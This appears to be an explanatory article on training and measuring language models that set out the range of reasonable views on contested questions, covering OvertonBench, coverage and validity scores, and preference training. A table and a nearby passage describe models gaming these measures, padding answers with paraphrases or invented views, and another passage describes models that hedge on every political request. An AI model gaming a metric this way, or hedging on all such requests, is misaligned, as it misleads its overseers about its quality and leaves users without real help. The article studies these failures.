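# Fine-tuning language models to give Overton-style answers, and when it is needed

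## What an Overton-style answer is and how a model can be made to give one

An Overton-style answer is a single reply to a contested question that sets out the reasonable views on it. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Researchers apply the term to large language models because people ask them questions about politics, morals and their own lives that have no settled answer.

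Take the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, use it as an illustration with three hypothetical positions: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep current access. A chatbot might reply, "Yes. Streets without cars are safer and quieter, so the city should close more of them." That is one view. It might reply that there are good points on both sides and that the city needs a balanced approach that works for everyone. Or it might reply like this:

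> Some people want many more car-free streets because they put safety and clean air first. Others would add them but exempt delivery vans, residents and disabled drivers. Others would keep access as it is because they depend on their cars or expect shops to lose business. Much of the disagreement is about how to weigh quieter streets against easier journeys.

Only the last reply is Overton-style. The vague middle one sounds fair, but it doesn't tell the reader what anyone wants or why, and it omits the concern of someone who can't walk far. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model can look neutral by giving one centrist or generic answer that leaves out minority views.

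### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) give the formal definition in *Position*. They call an answer correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. The standard for a reasonable answer is lower: suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. The Overton window of a question is the set of all its reasonable answers, and a reply is Overton-pluralistic if it contains or synthesises the whole set. In practice, replies leave out some reasonable answers, so researchers measure the share they cover, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues do with OvertonScore.

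The question of how many cars used a street last year has a correct answer, so a reply that offered several would be worse. Whether to close the street has no correct answer, and each of the three positions counts as reasonable if enough people hold it. Sorensen and colleagues don't say how many people are enough, but they suggest surveying a population, grouping the responses into clusters, and then polling again with some minimum level of support. Taken literally, the "or" in their test would admit a popular belief that the evidence has refuted. To avoid this, they allow extra restrictions from above, for safety or to filter out unreasonable answers, so somebody has to decide which answers to exclude. If they decide badly, the model produces false balance, giving a fringe claim the same standing as a well-supported one. One remedy that Sorensen and colleagues propose is to report how much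 support each view has, although they noted in 2024 that models were poor at this.

The window also depends on whose views count. People who live in the centre and people who drive in from the suburbs may well disagree about which policies for the centre's streets are reasonable. Wu and Bodhwani insist that anyone who claims pluralism name the people the claim refers to.

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish Overton pluralism from two other kinds. Steerable pluralism means that a model faithfully adopts a perspective when asked to. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, someone tells the model to prioritise access for people with limited mobility, and the test is whether the reply does so coherently. Distributional pluralism means that a model's answers, over many samples, match the proportions of views in a stated population. If residents split 50/30/20 between broad expansion, exemptions and the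 status quo, then 100 separate replies should split in about the same way.

It is easy to imagine models that pass one of these tests and fail the other two:

| Imaginary model | Overton | Steerable | Distributional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists all three positions every time, even when told to argue from one | passes | fails | fails |
| Picks one position at random in the ratio 50/30/20 and ignores instructions | fails | fails | passes |
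| Argues for broad expansion unless told to take another view, then does so faithfully | fails | passes | fails |

Steerable pluralism is compatible with either of the other kinds because it only concerns how a model responds to an instruction. Overton and distributional pluralism are in tension, because a model that puts every view into every reply has no spread of opinions left to compare with the population's. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a single model may be unable to satisfy both. Which kind is worth having depends on the use. A researcher simulating a survey needs the right proportions, but they don't help a resident who asks once and reads one reply. Half of such residents would read the case for broad expansion and never hear about exemptions.

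### What training changes and what a prompt changes

A language model uses a large set of numbers, called weights, to calculate how likely each possible word or piece of a word is to come next, given the text so far (the context). A developer can change the model's answers by changing the weights or the context.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next word across an enormous body of text, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the word that actually came next more probable. If half the people who write about car-free streets want more of them, the model learns to produce that opinion about half the time. Sorensen (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment*, a guest lecture at Stanford, therefore described pretraining as distributional learning, and added that people don't often write Overton-style answers on the internet. The model also learns the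 proportions of opinion among people who write online, and these people may not resemble the residents of any city.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts with good answers, written by people or by another model, and trains the model to predict those answers word by word, as in pretraining. For Overton-style replies, Sorensen and colleagues suggest gathering a set of reasonable answers to a question and training the model to produce a synthesis of them. SFT gives the model answers to imitate, but no direct information about which of two imperfect answers is better.

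Preference-based fine-tuning supplies that information. The model generates two answers to the same prompt, an annotator picks the better one, and many such picks train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score *r*. The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry model, which *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) writes in this form:

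$$P(a_1 \text{ preferred to } a_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(a_2) - r(a_1)}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, annotators are equally likely to pick either. They pick the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time when it leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two. Each answer gets only one score, which is a problem for contested questions. An annotator who wants car-free streets and one who hates them may pick opposite answers, and Sorensen and colleagues object that this kind of training treats such disagreement as noise around an average preference.

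Reinforcement learning then puts the scores to work. The model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Without some check, the model drifts towards whatever text the reward model happens to overrate. A crude reward for the number of views, for instance, could produce a list of twenty paraphrases. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving too far from where the model started, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the standard objective:

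$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, π the model in training and π_ref a frozen reference model, typically the model after SFT. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

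The best solution to this trade-off multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose the model gives an Overton-style answer to the car-free question 10% of the time and a one-view answer otherwise, and the Overton-style answer scores one point higher. Its share rises to 23% with β = 1, 45% with β = 0.5, and 86% with β = 0.25. Reinforcement learning of this kind makes an occasional behaviour frequent, but an answer with no chance under the old model stays at zero, so it helps if SFT has already taught the model to give Overton-style answers occasionally.

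Some methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the weights directly from the pairs of answers; the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls them direct-alignment algorithms. The reward also doesn't have to come from human preferences. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, works with any scoring rule. It samples several answers to one prompt, scores them, then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four replies to the car-free question cover one, one, one and three of the positions, and the score is that count, the first three get −0.58 each and the last gets +1.73, and the weights shift accordingly. If all four cover the same number, the reward provides no training signal on that prompt. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu,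 Son and Bogunovic, 2026) bases its method, OP-GRPO, on this procedure, with a reward for covering more views.

Prompting changes the model's context but not its weights. A user can add "set out the main views on this" to a question, or a company can put such an instruction into the system prompt, the text that the model receives before a conversation starts. The instruction can be a single sentence and takes effect at once, but it stops working as soon as somebody removes it, so Wu and Bodhwani call training the more durable intervention. A developer can also use both. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a system prompt that asks for multiple perspectives where people lack consensus. It also describes reinforcement learning towards written character traits, one of which is to explain different perspectives without defending only the liberal or the conservative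 one. The company reports that the system prompt can make a substantial difference but doesn't always work.

### Ability, habit and even treatment

"Balanced answers" can mean three things to a developer, and a model can have one of them without the others.

Listing the views when someone asks is the least demanding ability. Current models can largely do this, at least for disputes with two sides. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, had GPT 5.4 write balanced replies on 20 divisive American issues, with one short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence on trade-offs. They then had 7,434 people rate these replies and several other kinds. Approval of the balanced replies differed between the two sides by less than 5% on average. This is good evidence that the replies were balanced between two camps, but weaker evidence that they covered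 the full range of views, since nobody checked them for a missing third or fourth view.

In the same experiment, GPT could produce an evenly approved answer on request but, on average, did not produce one by default, when the prompt contained no instruction about balance or perspective. Its default answers won more approval from the liberal side than from the conservative side, as did those of Gemini, Claude and Llama, though not Grok's. Fu and colleagues call Overton pluralism explicit when the prompt asks for it and implicit when it doesn't, and they train for the implicit kind. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models also cover less of the range of views once the user has revealed a belief. If so, a resident who begins with "I'm sick of all this traffic" can expect a narrower answer than a neighbour who just asks the question.

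A model needs some default for when a user raises politics without saying what kind of answer they want. OpenAI (2025) uses a request to debate politics as one example of why the Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, contains defaults. In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, balanced perspectives on controversial topics are a default that businesses building on Claude can turn off, for example to produce one-sided material for debate practice. A developer who trains a model to give Overton-style answers by default will usually want it to stop on request, which is steerable pluralism.

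Even treatment concerns pairs of requests. If one resident asks for a leaflet in favour of car-free streets and another asks for one against them, neither wants an Overton-style answer, and even treatment means that both get equally good leaflets. Anthropic tests for this with 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing political perspectives, and it scores equal engagement separately from whether the replies acknowledge the other side. In the November 2025 results, Grok 4 scored much higher than Llama 4 for even-handedness (96% against 66%), but the two acknowledged opposing views about equally often, in 34% and 31% of replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies, and other models used as graders gave broadly similar results.

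Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* that a model which hedges on every political request treats both sides equally but helps neither. If asked to write a leaflet for each side, for example, it might fill both with caveats. This hedging could be mistaken for an Overton-style habit if nobody checked whether the replies contained any actual views.

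If a developer needs only the ability, an explicit prompt may be enough. It is less clear whether prompting is enough for the habit or for even treatment of different views. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that prompting and fine-tuning both move a model towards longer replies that combine what the untuned model would have spread over many samples, so a shift in that direction doesn't prove that training was necessary. A developer has to find out which of the three still requires a change to the weights after prompting, how much data that change needs, how much it reduces the variety of the model's answers, and how it alters the positions the model takes by default.

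## How the range of views in an answer is measured

Before a developer can tell whether training adds anything to a prompt, they need a way to score the answers. The usual score is coverage, the share of the reasonable views on a question that an answer represents. Poole-Dayan and colleagues define it as follows, where *W(x)* is the set of reasonable views on question *x* and *M(x)* is model *M*'s answer:

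$$\text{Coverage}(M,x)=\frac{1}{|W(x)|}\sum_{y\in W(x)}\mathbf{1}\{y\in M(x)\}$$

The last term is 1 if the answer represents view *y* and 0 if it doesn't, so the formula is just the number of represented views divided by the number of views. OvertonScore is the average coverage over *n* questions:

$$\text{OvertonScore}(M)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Coverage}(M,x_i)$$

Every view counts equally here, whether most people hold it or hardly anyone does. A weighted variant counts people instead, with *p_y* as the share of participants who hold view *y*:

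$$\text{Coverage}_W(M,x)=\sum_{y\in W(x)}p_y\,\mathbf{1}\{y\in M(x)\}$$

One of their questions asks whether the American government should tighten gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights, and they found six views on it. Suppose an answer represents two of these: that stricter laws would reduce violence (about 61% of participants), and that some regulation is needed but Second Amendment rights still stand (about 5%). Its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33, but its weighted coverage is about 0.66. OpenAI's o4-mini got these scores on the question, while the other seven models in the study got zero on both.

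### OvertonBench

The score can be zero even on a question where a chatbot can easily name two sides, because of how OvertonBench, the benchmark built on these formulas, determines whether an answer represents a view.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity and balanced by political party. Of the 60 questions they used, 15 were political and came from Model Slant, a study of how biased people find chatbots. The other 45 were about values and everyday life, such as "Is piracy theft?", and came from PRISM, a dataset of questions from people around the world. Each participant was given three questions. For each one, they wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' answers represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. This produced 28,992 ratings, with about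 60 people per question.

A clustering algorithm adapted from Polis, a system for online deliberation, uses the votes to group people who agree and disagree with the same statements. Each group counts as one view. An answer covers a view if that group's average rating of the answer is at least 4, which means "mostly represented".

The score depends on how each group rates the answer, and nobody checks whether the text mentions the group's view. One advantage is that an answer that caricatures gun owners is unlikely to get credit for including them. But an answer that gives every group one fair sentence might get a 3 from all of them and score zero. The theoretical maximum is 1.0, and the study included no answer written to reach it, so it is unclear how close a single readable reply could come.

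These are the scores, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions:

| Model | All 60 questions | 15 political | 45 values and everyday | All 60, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.219 | 0.492 | 0.530 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.309 | 0.433 | 0.440 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.397 | 0.289 | 0.433 | 0.519 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.268 | 0.442 | 0.492 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.358 | 0.395 | 0.486 |
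| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.226 | 0.445 | 0.442 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.261 | 0.427 | 0.484 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.350 | 0.282 | 0.367 | 0.429 |

The scores in the first column range from 0.35 to 0.41, according to the paper's summary. A question has seven or eight views on average, so a typical answer covers about three. An answer that covered exactly one view per question would score 0.169. If a view counts as covered when any of the eight answers satisfies its holders, the score rises to 0.687, which leaves nearly a third of the views without a satisfactory answer.

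The order of the models means little. In the first column, only Gemma differs reliably from the average, and the two sets of questions produce very different rankings. DeepSeek V3 ranks last on the political questions and first on the others, while o4-mini ranks first on the political questions and second to last on the others. A developer who tests a newly trained model only on politics would learn little about how it handles questions about family or religion.

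An answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question would get a weighted score of 0.524, higher than every model's score except DeepSeek V3's. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings within large groups may be noisier, because people who share a view don't always agree on whether an answer represents it.

It is also debatable whether an Overton-style answer should include the views of all these groups. On the question about firing government workers, the algorithm sorted about 60 people into 19 groups, and a group can consist of one person. On diversity programmes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.25 because it satisfied one group out of four, but its score weighted by group size was only 0.017 because that group had one participant. One person isn't a significant swath of the population, so under the definition of Sorensen and colleagues that person's view would count as reasonable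 only if some evidence supported it, and the clustering doesn't check for that. The opposite happened on gay conversion therapy, where Claude covered only 2 of 13 views but got a weighted score of 0.82 because most participants held one of those two.

To support their grouping of people, Poole-Dayan and colleagues report that people approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. Some of that gap is inevitable, since the algorithm formed the groups from the same votes. The ranking of models also depends somewhat on the cut-off of 4. When the researchers lowered it in steps to 3.6, the top three models stayed the same, but typically about five of the 28 pairs of models changed order.

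### Replacing the raters with a model

The study is too large to repeat after every training run, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also built an automated judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicts a participant's rating of one answer from what the participant wrote and how they rated the other seven. Its predictions are off by 0.66 points on average, compared with 0.70 for the average of those seven ratings.

The judge's rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores on the 15 political questions is much weaker evidence than it looks. The calculation replaces the human ratings of one model with the judge's predictions, ranks all eight models again, and averages the correlation over the eight possible replacements. Seven of the eight scores in each comparison are therefore the same human scores on both sides, so a judge that put the remaining model in a random place would still average 0.84.

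A stricter test compares the judge's scores for all eight models with the human scores, and the rank correlation is only 0.26. It is low mostly because the judge ranks Claude 3.7 Sonnet first and people rank it seventh. Without Claude, the correlation is 0.68. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the judge overrates Claude, and they recommend using the judge only as a first filter before a human study. Even as a filter it is not very accurate, since its top four models include three of the human top four, where a random choice would include two on average.

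The judge alone scored three later models on the political questions. Grok-4 got 0.348, GPT-5.1 got 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro got 0.188, all below o4-mini. Fu and colleagues scored GPT-5.4, with an explicit prompt, at 0.441 on both sets of questions. They used an adjusted version of the benchmark and a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so this doesn't show that GPT-5.4 would beat the models in the table.

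### Why coverage needs validity beside it

Adding another view to an answer never lowers its coverage, even if nobody holds that view. In the car-free streets example, the three reference views are to expand them broadly, expand them with exemptions, or keep current access. One reply explains the first two views. Another lists all three, then adds six that nobody in the city holds, such as banning only red cars or auctioning each street by the hour. The first reply has coverage of 0.67 and the second has perfect coverage, but the second badly distorts the debate.

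Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with validity, the share of the views in an answer that people actually hold or find defensible. With *O_M* for the views in the answer and *O_H* for the views that people support, they write:

$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{|O_M\cap O_H|}{|O_H|},\qquad \text{Validity}=\frac{|O_M\cap O_H|}{|O_M|}$$

The short reply has a validity of 2/2 (1.0), and the long one has a validity of 3/9 (0.33). Paraphrases can also inflate the counts, so Wu and Bodhwani want duplicates removed before counting.

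OvertonBench has no validity score. Participants say whether their own view is in the answer, so an invalid view doesn't lower the answer's score unless it annoys someone. Adding a validity score would require a nearly complete list of real views as well as a different denominator. In a sample of 60 people, a view that 1% of the population holds has only a 45% chance of appearing. If it doesn't appear, an answer that mentions it would lose marks for inventing it. Asking people directly whether each view is defensible would avoid this problem but require another round of ratings.

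Measuring range also requires counting the views in an answer, which language models don't do reliably. Using *PERSPECTRA*, a benchmark made from online debates, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) found that models overestimate the number of distinct views in a text and misread concessions. Overton-style answers are likely to contain many concessions. For example, a model could count "Shops may lose some trade, but the street should still close" as two positions when it is one.

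Coverage and validity don't measure how much space an answer gives each view. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) measured both which values models mentioned when reasoning about clinical cases and how evenly they spread their attention. The models mentioned most of the relevant values, with an average coverage of 0.86, but scored only 0.61 for evenness. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) found a similar imbalance across many replies when they compared book reviews by people and by models. Some models came close to covering the full range of perspectives but produced the rare ones too seldom.

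### Entailment against a fixed list

A cheaper way to measure coverage is to write the reference views in advance and have software check the answer for them. Fu and colleagues do this with natural language inference, in which a model estimates the probability that one text implies (entails) another. Their test set has 2,000 situations, each with at least five reference views. They report the average entailment probability and the share of cases in which it exceeds 0.33. This threshold is lenient, since a score of 0.4 passes even though, by the model's estimate, the answer more likely than not doesn't imply the view.

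The method is fast and repeatable, but its accuracy depends on the list of views. In this case a language model wrote the views, as values, rights and duties that bear on a situation, and human annotators reviewed them. More than half of the situations (16,123 of 31,028) contained at least one redundant view, which would have given an answer double credit for one idea. Fu and colleagues removed the duplicates, and where only three or four views remained, they had another model write more. An answer still loses no credit for omitting a view that neither model wrote. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes an alternative, PLURALEVAL, which takes its views from real crowd discussions.

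The matching also has problems. Before designing OvertonBench, Poole-Dayan tried to reproduce earlier entailment results but gave up because the method failed on long texts and on sentences with several claims, such as "Others would add them but exempt delivery vans, residents and disabled drivers." Entailment may also give credit for a hostile summary of a view. "Some people are too lazy to leave their cars at home" arguably implies that some people want to keep current access, but few of them would feel represented by it.

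The choice of measure can change which model looks better. Qwen3-8B, a small model that Fu and colleagues trained, has an average entailment score of 47.2, compared with 39.2 for GPT-5.4. On their version of OvertonBench, it scores lower than GPT-5.4, 0.428 to 0.441. The small model was trained on reference views from the same dataset as the entailment test, so some of its lead on that test probably comes from familiarity with the format.

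### Coverage and perceived neutrality

Using slant scores from the Model Slant study, Poole-Dayan and colleagues report that answers with more views strike readers as more biased. In Model Slant, 10,007 Americans compared anonymous answers from 24 models head to head on 30 political topics and made 180,126 judgements of their partisan slant, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

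Across the seven models and 15 questions that appear in both studies, the correlation between coverage and neutrality was −0.41, so models that covered more views tended to look more slanted. Poole-Dayan and colleagues see a potential trade-off. They argue that an answer that includes several views can look biased, and that a vague centrist answer can look neutral.

A trade-off between coverage and neutrality is plausible, but seven models are too few to show it. The correlation of −0.41 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.89 to +0.50, so the data are compatible with a strong trade-off, no relationship, or a moderate relationship in the other direction. If coverage and neutrality were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would occur about 36% of the time. With seven models, only a correlation beyond about ±0.75 would be statistically significant, and a correlation of −0.41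 would need about 24 models to be significant. These calculations overstate the evidence because they treat the models as independent, although two come from OpenAI and two from Meta. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest coverage and ranked second for slant in Model Slant as a whole, and a single model like that can account for much of a correlation among seven.

Some individual answers show the opposite pattern. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes an answer from an Alibaba model that called for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. Readers saw it as left-leaning. When the researchers prompted a Google model to be neutral, it gave strong arguments from both sides. In that pair, the answer with more views was also the neutral one, though two sides are fewer than the nine views that OvertonBench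 found on the death penalty. Perceived slant also has a weakness as a measure. Andrew Hall, who co-wrote the study, concedes that what readers find neutral may not be factually correct.

### The measures as training targets

A measure that works tolerably well for comparing finished models can fail once a model trains against it, because training will find the cheapest way to raise the score. For these measures, the cheapest ways are fairly easy to guess:

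| Training target | What it would reward |
|---|---|
| Unweighted coverage | Long lists, with as much credit for one person's view as for the majority's |
| Weighted coverage | Satisfying the largest group and skipping the small ones |
| Validity alone | Stating one familiar view and stopping |
| Entailment with reference views | Sentences that resemble the wording of the list |
| The automated judge's ratings | Whatever Gemini believes would make people feel represented, including its errors |
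| Low perceived slant | Cautious two-sided answers, even if they omit a third or fourth view |

Approval by both political sides and consistency across mirrored requests measure fairness between sides more than the number of views in an answer.

When Fu and colleagues trained a model with a reward for coverage but none for keeping the views distinct, its answers kept getting longer. Adding a reward for the share of distinct views stabilised the length. This addresses paraphrasing, but neither reward penalises an invented view, which can count as distinct even if nobody holds it.

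## What ordinary post-training already does to the range of views

Developers train most chatbots to be helpful in general and don't reward them for covering several views, but the chatbots often do so anyway. A base model, which has had only pretraining, usually gives one opinion per answer to a contested question. After post-training (usually supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training), the same model more often includes several opinions in one answer. Any special training for Overton-style answers therefore has to improve on what ordinary post-training already achieves.

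### How a mild preference becomes a habit

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best trade-off between reward and KL penalty by setting the derivative of the objective with respect to each answer's probability to zero. With λ as the multiplier that keeps the probabilities adding up to one, this gives:

$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi^*(y)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

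Dividing this expression for one answer by the same expression for another shows what happens to the odds between them:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

With β = 0.1, a lead of 0.3 multiplies the odds by e³, or about 20.

In an invented example, a city's residents are again split 50/30/20 between broad expansion of car-free streets, exemptions and current access. Each resident gives a reply 1 point if it argues for their own view, 0 if it argues for another, and 0.8 if it fairly sets out all three. The average rewards are then 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the one-sided replies and 0.8 for the combined reply. The model starts out giving the combined reply only 5% of the time, and β is 0.1.

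| Reply | Old probability | Reward | e^(r/β) | Old probability × e^(r/β) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand broadly | 0.50 | 0.5 | 148.4 | 74.2 | 32.2% |
| Expand with exemptions | 0.30 | 0.3 | 20.1 | 6.0 | 2.6% |
| Keep current access | 0.15 | 0.2 | 7.4 | 1.1 | 0.5% |
| All three views | 0.05 | 0.8 | 2,981 | 149.0 | 64.7% |

The combined reply goes from rare to usual, and the average coverage of a single reply rises from 0.37 to 0.76. A resident who asks once now has a 65% chance of reading the case for current access, up from 20%, but that case now almost never appears alone. When the trained model gives only one view, it argues for broad expansion 91% of the time, compared with 53% before training. So a model that usually sounds balanced can still lean heavily one way and show it only in a minority of its replies. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring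 Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, warn that reliably finding out what position a model holds is harder than it first appears.

The preference behind this change is weak. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.3 means that annotators pick the combined reply over the case for broad expansion only 57% of the time. If they chose among all four replies by the same rule, they would pick the combined one 35% of the time and the others 26%, 21% and 19%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes a model as "preference matching" if its answers follow such proportions, and shows how far ordinary training can depart from them. If annotators split 51% to 49% between two answers, a model trained to maximise reward with no penalty gives only the more popular one.

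The KL penalty prevents that extreme, but it doesn't protect rarer views well. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that standard preference training can amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude. The paper traces this to the penalty, because a single setting, β, controls both how close the model stays to its starting point and how varied its answers are. A developer who lowers β to make the model follow the rewards more closely also reduces variety. The paper's method, Soft Preference Learning, controls the two separately.

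Direct preference optimization (DPO), a direct-alignment algorithm, produces the same result. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the reward implied by a DPO-trained model is β times the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities. In the car-free example, this reward is 0.256 for the combined reply and −0.044 for broad expansion, which matches the combined reply's lead of 0.3. The formula is less reliable for answers that the starting model hardly ever gives, which may include the combined reply in some base models.

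The result in this example depends on how much people like a reply that includes views they reject. If residents gave the combined reply 0.7 instead of 0.8, it would reach 40%, and at 0.5 it would reach only 8%. The result also depends on how evenly opinion is divided. Suppose 80% of residents want broad expansion, 15% want exemptions and 5% want to keep access. The one-sided case for expansion then earns 0.8, the same as the combined reply, so training leaves the one-sided case ten times as likely as the combined reply, which ends up at about 9%. Replies that argue only for one of the two smaller views practically disappear. General preference training should therefore produce many-sided answers mainly where annotators disagree. On a question that divides the public but not the annotators, it could produce one-sided answers.

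### The test on Llama 2

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024), Thom Lake, Eunsol Choi and Greg Durrett looked for this change in real models. They compared the 7-billion-parameter base version of Meta's Llama 2 with its post-trained version, Llama 2 Chat. They also gave the base model URIAL, a prompt consisting of general instructions and three example questions with answers written by people.

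Each model answered 434 short questions on disputed topics from ConflictingQA, such as whether Pluto is a planet, and 50 open questions from LIMA-OE, such as "Who is the greatest woman in history?" It answered every question five times. GPT-4 rated the answers' helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured the overlap in word stems between two answers to the same question, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

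| | Base | Base with URIAL prompt | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ConflictingQA** | | | |
| Words per answer | 37 | 203 | 412 |
| Similarity between answers | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Helpfulness | 2.21 | 4.00 | 4.78 |
| **LIMA-OE** | | | |
| Words per answer | 149 | 261 | 552 |
| Similarity between answers | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Helpfulness | 3.08 | 4.34 | 4.94 |

Judged by similarity alone, post-training seems to have removed much of the model's variety. To see how the opinions had changed, the researchers had GPT-4 label each ConflictingQA answer "yes", "no", "both" or "other", where "both" meant that the answer gave information from both perspectives. Most of the base model's answers were a plain yes or no, and relatively few were "both". The chat model gave "both" much more often and was more consistent across its five answers. The car-free example shows the same pattern, with one combined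 reply replacing several single-view ones.

Lake and colleagues then checked whether useful content had been lost. They had GPT-4 rate how much of each base answer was missing from the chat model's answer, and how helpful the base answer was. Base answers with a lot of missing content tended to be unhelpful, and some weren't answers at all, such as a block of computer data. The helpful ones mostly contained points that also appeared in the chat model's answer. One chat answer therefore combined material from several base answers and left out much of the unhelpful content.

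I put less weight on this second finding than on the shift to "both". GPT-4 had also been post-trained, and it may have marked down blunt or unusual opinions as unhelpful. Five samples are also too few to find rare views reliably. A view that appears in 5% of base answers has only a 23% chance of appearing among five. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which favours likely words and makes rare views even rarer. They acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover perspectives missing from the base model.

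### How far a prompt reproduced the change

The URIAL prompt moved the base model part of the way toward Llama 2 Chat, as the table shows. Lake and colleagues then tried to get the base model to imitate the chat model more closely. For each question, they generated five answers with the prompted base model and measured how similar the closest one was to the chat model's answer. On ConflictingQA, the URIAL prompt scored 0.24, and a prompt with examples written by the chat model, chosen to resemble the question, scored 0.27. Two of the chat model's own answers had a similarity of 0.36.

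The best prompt reached 0.31 on ConflictingQA and 0.33 on LIMA-OE, where the target was 0.34. But this prompt included a two- or three-sentence summary of the answer that the base model was supposed to imitate. The result shows that a base model can write such an answer when given the gist, but it might not cover both sides without the summary.

Comparing the best of five answers with an average pair also favors the prompt. The answers written with the summary averaged only 0.25 on ConflictingQA. Taking the best answer is fair for the researchers' claim, which is about what the base model can produce on some attempts. But a resident who asks once gets an average answer, so for them the gap between prompting and post-training is wider.

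### Questions with more than two answers

Labelling answers "yes", "no" or "both" can't show whether a third view is missing. If someone asks whether the city should close more streets to cars, a reply with one argument for and one against counts as "both", even if it never mentions exemptions.

An answer that contradicts itself could also count as "both", even if it describes no disagreement between people. For example, when Llama 2 Chat was asked whether the entropy of the universe always increases, its answer began with the claim that it does and ended with the conclusion that it doesn't necessarily. Several ConflictingQA questions have a correct or nearly settled answer, so more "both" answers to those questions may mean more false balance.

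In *VITAL*, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test, on health decisions. They collected 1,649 situations with an average of seven relevant values each. For refusing a vaccination, for example, the values are health, autonomy and the duty to protect others. They used an entailment model to measure the share of values each answer covered, and compared eight models before and after post-training, without any special prompt.

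Coverage rose in all eight models. It rose from 15.6% to 20.8% for Llama 2 7B, from 12.7% to 26.7% for ChatGPT, and from 23.1% to 38.6% for Gemma-7B, which scored highest. The average rose from 17% to 26%, an increase of less than one value in seven. The effect therefore extends beyond yes-or-no questions, but it is small. Some of it may come from longer answers, which have more chances to match something on the list. A reply can also name a value without representing the view behind it, for example by mentioning autonomy without explaining why anyone would refuse a vaccine.

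The gain isn't universal either. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) made the same kind of comparison on general moral situations, and coverage rose in two of its models and fell in a third. These models are now old, and none of these studies repeats the before-and-after comparison on a current one. Even the more recent chatbots that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested missed most of the views.

Rare views seem to be affected most. The model-written book reviews that Majer and colleagues studied under-represented them, even at a high sampling temperature and when the models wrote as different personas, both of which should bring out unusual opinions. The study compared the models with people, not with base models, so we can't tell from it how much of this is due to post-training.

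### What happens when the user reveals a belief

Users often hint at their own opinions. Mundada, Surana and colleagues studied the effect of these hints in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, which introduces a scoring method, PLURALEVAL, and a dataset, WildSCOPE.

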